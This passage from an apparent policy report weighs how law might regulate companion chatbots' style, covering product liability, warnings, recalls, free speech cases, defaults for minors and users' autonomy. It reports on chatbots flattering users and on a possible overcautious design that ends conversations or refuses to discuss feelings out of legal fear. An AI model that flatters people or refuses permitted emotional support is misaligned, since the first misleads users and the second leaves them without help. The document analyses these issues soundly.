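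People can claim compensation for death and injury, including "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. A user who develops diagnosed depression could qualify. A user could not claim just for feeling dependent on a companion chatbot or seeing friends less often.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use and the needs of the group the product is meant for, so a companion chatbot for teenagers has to meet their needs, not those of an average adult. The directive also eases the burden of proof by letting courts presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

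However, the directive's preamble excludes mere information. The EU's highest court took the same view of the old law in 2021. A newspaper reader had followed a printed tip to put grated horseradish on her skin and had a bad reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer counts as information in this sense.

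Both this exclusion and Conway's ruling give plaintiffs a reason to blame a chatbot's design, including its style, instead of what it told them. Plaintiffs may therefore exaggerate how much of the harm comes from style. The research on delusions and sycophancy suggests that what a chatbot endorses often matters more than its tone.

### Reminders that the chatbot isn't human

A warning is the cheapest remedy for a dangerous product. California requires companion chatbots to disclose that they aren't human if a reasonable user might think otherwise, and New York requires periodic reminders whether or not anyone is confused, as Baker McKenzie explains. (Unlike disclaimers on medical advice, these reminders concern the speaker and not the answer.)

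Reminders could help people who mistake a chatbot for a person, such as Thongbue Wongbandue, who set out to meet a woman who didn't exist. Even then, a character that insists it is real could weaken the reminder's effect. Most users already know they are talking to a chatbot, so a reminder tells them nothing new, and knowing this didn't stop Kirk and colleagues' participants from becoming attached.

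A reminder could also hurt. Suppose an isolated man tells a chatbot that nobody would notice if he died, and a banner tells him he is talking to a machine. He might take it as confirmation that nobody is listening, or leave the chat before the chatbot can suggest a helpline. This risk is plausible, but neither of the large four-week trials tested it. In Kim and colleagues' study, adolescents felt less close to a chatbot that mentioned having no feelings, but that version also differed in other ways, so the study can't isolate the reminder's effect.

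The wording of reminders probably matters. One New York bill would have chatbots state that they are computer programs and add, "It is unable to feel emotion." The first statement corrects a mistake about identity, but the second also contradicts any affection the character has expressed, so it is more likely both to weaken an attachment and to upset someone who depends on the character. A provider could reduce the risk by showing reminders at the start of a conversation and withholding them during a crisis.

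Product law offers a better model for warnings, because it requires companies to disclose dangers that users don't already know about. The maker of a companion chatbot, for example, might have to warn parents that some users keep wanting the chatbot after they stop enjoying it. Even a good warning doesn't excuse a company from adopting a safer design where one is reasonable.

### A non-personified default for minors

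ARI's proposal for minors is essentially the plain default from the worked example, except that a guardian controls the setting. The chatbot would identify itself as an automated system, use an informational tone, not promise loyalty and avoid simulating a personality. The standards agency NIST would test how different replies affect people and publish guidance.

The proposal also has an exemption that could matter more than the default. A company could offer minors a personified style from the start if the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, found that it had done robust safety testing. Requiring companies to use the plain style or produce evidence for another is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, and it gives them a reason to pay for the missing trials. But ARI doesn't specify what a trial would have to show, and most friendly chatbots might pass if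 a month without measurable harm were enough.

ARI argues that minors lose little, because chatbots can give information and help with creative work without a human persona. Some of the evidence it cites makes this less certain. In one experiment with a digital learning agent, most of the children's messages were social rather than educational. ARI sees danger in this because many of the messages were sexual, abusive, or about drugs or violence, but the result also shows that children want more from these programs than information. The adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study may also have found the plain version less helpful.

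The benefit is uncertain too. ARI quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who fears that too much contact with machines incapable of empathy will make children lose their own empathy, but this is a prediction. For adults, Kirk and colleagues' figures imply that a cold persona would prevent about one in six cases of apparent dependence, but nobody has a comparable estimate for children.

A plain default can still be kind, however, like the transparent chatbot in Kim and colleagues' study. Children would lose less if regulators required that style than if they required the formal manner that Kirk and colleagues tested. Regulators would have to make clear that kindness is allowed, because a nervous company might otherwise delete every kind word.

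### Recalls

*From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a policy paper for Brookings, proposes requiring companies to prove new companion chatbots safe before launch and letting an agency recall those already in use. Companies would also have to report harmful effects and changes in use, such as people spending more hours with a chatbot. The agency could be the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body.

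Recalling a chatbot is technically easy. Carmakers fix some faults with remote software updates, and Bernstein points out that a provider could disable a harmful feature in the same way. OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update was in effect a voluntary recall, and it took only days. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary too. Bernstein argues that the threat of a compulsory recall makes companies test more carefully, and that a rule that applied to all companies would protect a cautious one from losing users to more engaging rivals.

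Bernstein also wants to describe bans on companion chatbots for minors as recalls, because a company could return to the market with a safer product. This comparison is less convincing. A recall normally follows evidence that a particular product is defective, whereas New York's law bans listed features in every chatbot, even without evidence that they did harm. The law also gives a company no way to bring back a flattering chatbot by proving it safe, while a recalled car can return once its maker has fixed the known fault.

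The proof that Bernstein demands may also be impossible to provide. Before a recalled product could return, the company might have to show that the product doesn't disrupt children's social development. That study could take so many years that the model would be obsolete before it ended. Bernstein notes that more than a third of drug applications first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. But drug companies know what their trials have to measure. Without an agreed measure for companion chatbots, a recall could become a permanent ban.

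Remote recalls also change a companion overnight, the kind of change that distressed Replika's users. Bernstein treats this distress as a reason to act before more people become attached. It is equally a reason to recall only styles with strong evidence against them, and to give users notice unless the danger is urgent.

Enforcement would mostly happen through Apple's and Google's app stores. That would stop many casual users, but others would switch to a website, as SpicyChat's users could.

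The reporting duty is the most useful part of the proposal because it would help even if the agency never ordered a recall. California has made a small start by requiring companies, from July 2027, to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in crisis or if the chatbot gets better at detecting crises.

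### Liability afterwards or rules beforehand

The main advantage of liability is that courts can judge a whole conversation. A jury can consider what a compliment encouraged, while New York's law has to treat the compliment the same way in every context. Liability also covers styles that no legislator has thought of.

Lawsuits can uncover evidence that outside researchers can't get. The lawyers who asked the California court to combine the ChatGPT cases expect to examine terabytes of electronic records, which might show whether OpenAI knew that a style was risky. But when a case settles early, as Garcia's did, the public may learn very little.

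Delay is a serious drawback of lawsuits. In the first social media addiction case to reach a jury, a young woman sued in 2023, but jury selection began only in January 2026, according to *Social Media Companies Face Landmark Child Safety Litigation* (2026). Two months later, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable. The coordinated ChatGPT cases arose from GPT-4o, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. OpenAI has since released several generations of models. A verdict could compensate the families, but developers might learn little from it about the style of current models.

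Companies often react before a verdict, though. Some began changing their practices after Kentucky sued Character.AI, partly over its human-like design, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

Verdicts can also be inconsistent. The young woman won her case, but a California appeals court refused to revive claims by four school districts against social media companies, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The two results don't contradict each other, because the plaintiffs and legal theories differed, but they show how much the outcome depends on both. Counting Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims about ChatGPT. One court might order OpenAI to make ChatGPT less friendly while another finds nothing wrong with it.

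The threat of lawsuits can make chatbots worse for the people those lawsuits are meant to protect. If a chatbot comforts a suicidal user who later dies, the family can produce the transcript in court. If it gives a crisis line number and ends the conversation, and the user dies alone, the family has much less to blame on the company. The legally safest chatbot may therefore be one that refuses to discuss feelings. Regulations can have the same effect, but a legislature can at least state in advance that supportive replies are allowed, while a company worried about lawsuits has to guess what a jury will decide.

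Advance rules work best for styles that are easy to name and have little value, such as a chatbot's claim to be human or to hold a medical licence. Regulators would gain nothing by waiting for an injury before forbidding these. Liability works better for harm that builds up over months, because the same words can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. The EU's directive connects the two approaches, since a company that breaks a safety rule will find it harder to deny in court that its product was defective.

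## Free speech, personal choice and the cost of restriction

Premise 5 is about weighing a rule's benefits against its drawbacks and against the alternatives. In the United States, that comparison may not settle the matter, because a court can strike down a rule on speech even if the rule would prevent more harm than it causes. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that a legislature can't remove protection from a kind of speech just because its harm to society seems to outweigh its value.

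### Whether a compliment is protected speech

The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies, so OpenAI can train flattery out of ChatGPT voluntarily. When a state requires this, judges first ask what kind of rule it is. The main tests appear in two U.S. Supreme Court decisions, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) and *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). The chatbot examples below are only illustrations, because the Court has not ruled on any of them.

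| Kind of rule | What the state must show | Possible chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts speech because of its content | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule (strict scrutiny) | No flattery |
| Burdens speech only incidentally, whatever the message | An important interest, and not much more burden than necessary (intermediate scrutiny) | No notifications to children at night |
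| Makes a seller disclose plain, uncontroversial facts | Usually less than strict scrutiny requires | "This is an AI" |
| Restricts unprotected speech, such as fraud | Any rational basis | No fake medical licence to sell advice |

A ban on flattery would probably face strict scrutiny, which rules rarely survive. This report's distinction between style and information doesn't help the state, because American law protects both. In 1971 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Paul Cohen, who had worn a jacket with an obscene slogan against the military draft inside a courthouse. He presumably wouldn't have been prosecuted for a politely worded jacket, so California was in effect punishing his style. A ban on flattery or on giving opinions is also a rule about content, because an enforcer has to read a chatbot's sentence to know whether it does either.

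*Chiles* makes it harder for a state to argue that it is regulating a product's design rather than speech. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor in Colorado, challenged the state's ban on trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, as it applied to talk therapy. Colorado argued that it was regulating a treatment. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that calling speech a treatment doesn't turn it into conduct, and that the test is whether the law restricts speech in the case at hand. It sent the case back to the lower courts, but SCOTUSblog reports that the Court strongly hinted the ban would fail.

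Colorado's law also had the problem of favouring one viewpoint, because it let counsellors support a client's identity but not help to change it. A flattery ban may not have this problem. In a separate opinion, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a law that restricts content without taking sides would raise "a different and more difficult question". She noted that the Court has often been less strict where there is little risk of officials suppressing ideas. Only one other justice joined her, and she was writing about health care. Still, her reasoning could help a state defend a flattery ban, since governments have no view on whether a teenager's poem is good. It would be less help in defending New York's ban on opinions, which would stop a chatbot from telling a 17-year-old what it thinks of a war or an election, even if the teenager asked.

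The ruling is also relevant to the choice between lawsuits and advance rules. The Court distinguished Colorado's law from malpractice suits, in which a patient has to prove an injury, because that requirement leaves more room for speech. Suits such as *Raine v. OpenAI* may therefore survive a constitutional challenge more easily than New York's penalties, which can apply even when no one has been hurt.

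Critics think *Chiles* went too far. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* describes it as the first case to apply First Amendment strict scrutiny to a state's power to protect children from harmful therapy. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) says it will probably weaken the argument that states may regulate professionals' speech more freely. That could endanger bans on chatbot therapy, but it is less of a threat to bans on chatbots claiming to be licensed. The Court accepted that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications, and a false claim to a licence that persuades people to pay for advice is close to fraud.

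### Whose speech it is

All of this assumes that a chatbot's output is someone's speech, which the judge in the Garcia case wasn't prepared to do at an early stage. Companies argue that the speech is theirs. In a 2026 suit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, xAI claimed that the state would force its chatbot Grok to abandon its "disinterested pursuit of truth", according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* sets out the argument that a rule on output limits users' freedom to receive information, which would work even if the output were no one's speech.

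In August 2026, however, a judge declined to block California's restrictions on personalised social media feeds for minors, describing such feeds as a "mirror" of users' own interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A sycophantic chatbot is also a kind of mirror, but it writes new sentences in a style its developer has chosen, while a feed only selects and orders posts.

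The more deliberately a company designs a chatbot's persona, the stronger its claim that the persona is its own expression. But deliberate design also helps an injured user argue that the company chose the style that hurt her. A company that has argued in court that it carefully crafted its chatbot's voice would also have difficulty arguing in a later case that nobody could have controlled what the chatbot wrote.

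### Children and default settings

A rule limited to children is somewhat easier to defend. *Brown* concerned a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. The Supreme Court held that a state may protect children from harm, but has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". It rejected California's argument that games are special because players take part in the violence. A legislator might similarly argue that chatbots are special because they respond to users.

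The Court also found the evidence weak. The studies didn't prove that violent games make children aggressive, and the effects they found were small and no different from those of other media, such as cartoons, which California had not restricted. The evidence on chatbots is better in one way, because Kirk and colleagues assigned personas at random. But they studied adults, and found more attachment without a measurable loss of wellbeing. A judge could also ask why a film character may tell a child "I love you" when a chatbot may not. New York's best answer is probably that, unlike a film made for everyone, the chatbot says it to one child, every night, in reply to what that child has just confided. The state could also argue that a ban on flattery keeps hardly any ideas from children.

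*Paxton* supports age checks for New York's clause on sexual material much better than for its clauses on style. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. It applied only intermediate scrutiny because minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, so the burden on adults was incidental. FIRE, an American free speech group, explains that the lower standard depends on this point. Compliments and opinions aren't obscene for anyone, so the same reasoning doesn't cover them.

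A default is also easier to defend than a ban. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the *Paxton* ruling lets burdens on speech face a milder test than bans do. But courts can still block a default. In February 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked Virginia's one-hour default limit on social media for under-16s (Kalau, 2026).

Other courts have split over similar laws. In June a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media, a decision that Techdirt's *netchoice* attacks as a moral panic. The same month, a judge in Nebraska blocked age checks and parental consent but kept a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

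### Where the court challenges stand

Nobody seems to have challenged New York's S9051B or California's companion chatbot laws in court by early December 2026. The nearest cases concern other products or harms. xAI's Colorado suit is about discrimination. In September, a federal judge refused xAI's request to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) reports that the judge held xAI's delay of almost three months against it, so any company that objects to New York's law has a reason to sue soon.

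NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, is the most likely challenger. In November it sued New York over a law on personalised feeds (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*) and over compulsory warning labels on social media (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). It objects that the labels make websites recite the state's opinion. In a similar suit in Minnesota, NetChoice (2026) already quotes *Chiles*. A reminder that a chatbot is an AI should be safer from challenge, because nobody disputes that fact. But one New York bill would have chatbots add "It is unable to feel emotion", which some philosophers would dispute.

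A challenger may have to attack the New York law piece by piece. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) points to a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court declined to rule on two social media laws as a whole, because they had too many different applications. New York could therefore lose its ban on opinions and keep its ban on promoting suicide.

European courts apply a different test. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but lets a state restrict it if the restriction has a clear basis in law, serves a legitimate aim such as protecting health, and is proportionate. A court would weigh the evidence that flattery harms children against the loss to companies and users, and ask whether a milder rule would be enough. This test is close to premise 5. If the evidence is weak, a court might reject a ban on friendly chatbots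 for adults but could well uphold a default for children.

### Knowing what the law forbids

A speaker who can't tell what a law forbids has to risk a penalty or avoid saying anything it might forbid. Companies usually avoid the risk, so a vague rule suppresses lawful speech too. It also lets officials decide after the fact whom to punish, perhaps because they dislike the company. For these reasons, American courts require laws on speech to be clearer than most others. Two of the justices who voted against California's law in *Brown* would have struck it down for vagueness alone.

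Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 compliments a day, of which 1,000 are flattery and 9,000 are fair praise. The provider adds a filter that classifies each kind correctly 70% of the time, which is roughly how often the better AI judges matched people's ratings of flattery in Huang and colleagues' study. The filter removes 700 pieces of flattery and 2,700 pieces of fair praise. The other 300 pieces of flattery still reach users and could bring penalties, so the provider's safest course is to remove all praise, including praise that helps a struggling student see which half of her essay works.

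Regulations could reduce this problem. New York's attorney general could publish a definition of flattery, examples on both sides of the line, and a rate of violations below which the state won't act. A legislature could also create a safe harbour, which shields companies from penalties if they meet certain conditions. American law on children's online privacy already has one for companies that follow industry guidelines approved by the Federal Trade Commission. A chatbot provider might qualify by passing an audit on unpublished conversations and fixing any faults within 30 days. It might lose the protection if it knew about a harmful pattern and did nothing.

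This would address the complaint about vagueness fairly well, but it would also give companies a test to train their chatbots for. It wouldn't address the free speech objection, since a ban on compliments restricts speech however clearly it is written.

### Adults who want a warm or forceful companion

Free speech law protects listeners partly because they should be able to decide for themselves what to hear. John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of this idea in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good, physical or moral, isn't a sufficient reason.

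The widower who is content with his affectionate companion chatbot has a strong case on this principle, and so does a woman who wants her chatbot to bully her into exercising because gentle reminders have never worked. A regulator who removes these chatbot styles for the users' own good has to claim to know their interests better than they do.

Mill's principle has limits. He excluded children and people who still need others to look after them, which covers the 16-year-old and arguably someone in a manic episode. He also thought that anyone may stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is only possible, Mill thought the man should just be warned and then allowed to take the risk. For adults, that supports a plain default with a clear explanation of what the warmer setting may do, but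 not a ban.

The rule would also bind the company and not the widower. Mill thought the law must tolerate gambling but was unsure whether it must tolerate gambling houses, whose owners profit from encouraging it. A provider that earns more when users are attached is in a similar position to those owners. But removing the only supplier of something also takes it away from the customer, so this argument supports limits on how companies promote a persona more strongly than a ban on selling one.

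### When the style changes what people want

The usual reply is that the widower's preference isn't fully his own, because the companion helped to create it. There is some evidence that using a chatbot can shape a person's later preferences. A month with a friendly model made Kirk and colleagues' participants more inclined to seek AI companionship, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot.

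The same trial also weakens the reply. Participants grew to like the cold models over the weeks, so a plain style shapes preferences too. People have no uninfluenced preference that a regulator could restore by imposing a plain style.

Taken alone, the reply would also justify far too much, because if shaping a preference were enough to justify restriction, the state could restrict nearly anything that people come to love. Piano lessons make people want to play the piano. Novels, churches, universities and close friends all change what people want, often by being warm or sounding certain, and advertising exists mainly to do so.

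The argument needs another criterion to distinguish a manipulative companion from a piano teacher. One possible criterion is whether people would reject the influence if they understood it, as with the users in Sharma and colleagues' study who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. Another is whether they show signs of dependence. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a friendly style adds roughly four such users in every 100. A regulator therefore has reason to worry about those four, but not to overrule the roughly 75 who show no signs of dependence.

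A provider could respect both groups by letting users who have spent a few months with a warm persona try a plain one for a week and then choose which to keep. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a week without their companion could distress the most attached users. But if users chose after trying both, their choice would be much harder to dismiss as a result of the persona's influence.

### What some users would lose

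Some people could lose much more from a plainer style than the average adult in the trials would. The trials didn't study these people separately, so for most of them this claim rests only on reasoning.

A housebound woman who is alone all day might miss a friendly chatbot far more than a student with flatmates would. A man with an intellectual disability may manage well with short, definite instructions from a familiar character but struggle to follow a paragraph full of qualifications. Someone who dreads phone calls might rehearse one with a patient, encouraging chatbot but give up on one that is formal and impersonal. Anxious people could also benefit from a plainer style, however, if a warm one encourages them to seek reassurance 20 times a day.

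Restricting chatbot styles could be unfair to students without tutors. A family with money can pay a tutor to say "I think your argument falls apart in the third paragraph, but the opening is lovely". New York's law would probably forbid a chatbot from saying this to a child, because it contains an opinion and perhaps flattery. The chatbot could still point out the gap in the argument, and a good plain style can be kind, but the children who would lose the opinions and praise are mostly those who have nobody else to offer them.

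A rule that discourages certainty can still leave room for the forceful style that emergencies seem to call for, because a chatbot can be certain about what a patient should do without being certain of the diagnosis. If a patient describes crushing chest pain, it can reply, "This may not be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now." Even if only one such patient in ten is having a heart attack, calling is right for all ten. A rule that requires calibration can allow this reply. One that requires a fixed amount of hedging could delay the call by making the patient first read three sentences about the limits of the chatbot's knowledge.

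Some proposals would restrict access to chatbots as well as their style. New York's S5668 would shut down certain companion chatbots for 24 hours after a user expresses possible thoughts of self-harm, according to FIRE. This would end a conversation that might be making things worse, but it would also cut off an isolated person when they may most want a reply, and they would learn not to mention such thoughts again.

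### Who decides how chatbots talk

A state that controls tone could misuse that power or be wrong. The majority in *Chiles* pointed out that American psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a disorder, so a law from that time could have forbidden counsellors to reassure gay clients. A rule on which feelings a chatbot may validate could make the same kind of mistake in every conversation at once.

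But without regulation, a few companies, rather than users, set chatbots' tone, and they can change it without notice, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are also trying to write state safety rules in ways that exempt some of their key products. If they succeed, a law could restrict small companion apps but exempt the general assistants that many more people confide in.

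Complying with restrictions costs small providers more per user than large ones. Baker Botts (2026), a law firm, counted 78 chatbot bills in 27 states in the first weeks of the year. Suppose that audits, age checks and legal advice cost $500,000 a year. A company with 50 million users would pay one cent per user, while a company with 10,000 users would pay $50. Exempting small companies would remove this burden, but vulnerable users may most need the rule on an obscure companion app with no safety staff. Publicly funded standard tests would lower small providers' costs while keeping them under the rule.

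A single federal law would also reduce the burden, and Congress has drafts of one. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a proposal to override some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording may not cover New York's law, which governs what operators' chatbots may say to users rather than how developers must build the model.

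A Senate draft reported in September seems broader. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The state chatbot laws remain in force for now. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, and President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court but can't repeal them. The federal law that the order proposed would leave child safety rules to the states.

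New York and California have chosen very different approaches, and comparing the results could show whether a list of banned styles protects children better than audits do. If a federal law overrode both states' laws without regulating style, even people who dislike those laws would lose that evidence, and companies would decide which styles their chatbots use.

### Narrower rules and milder ones

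Most of these objections lose force when a rule covers only minors or only sets a default, but they don't all shrink together.

| Objection | Ban for everyone | Ban for minors | Default that adults can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Very strong | Strong for opinions, weaker for flattery, weak for sexual material | Weaker, but a default can still fail in court |
| Vagueness | Strong | Just as strong | Just as strong for the provider, though a mistake costs adults less |
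| Paternalism | Very strong | Weak, except for older teenagers | Weak |
| Lost benefits | Spread over all users | Concentrated on isolated teenagers and those without tutors | Mostly on people who never find the setting |
| State control of tone | Greatest | Limited to children | Limited to the starting point |

Limiting a rule to children or to adults' default settings hardly makes it less vague, because a provider still has to know what counts as flattery. A ban for minors also requires age checks, which a ban for everyone does not, so adults may have to provide a selfie or an identity document to avoid the restriction.

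A less warm default for everyone requires no age check if any user can change it, but then a 12-year-old can change it too. If the law lets only adults change it, those who want the warmer style have to prove their age. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether it is worse to let some children use an affectionate persona or to require an age check for every adult who wants one.
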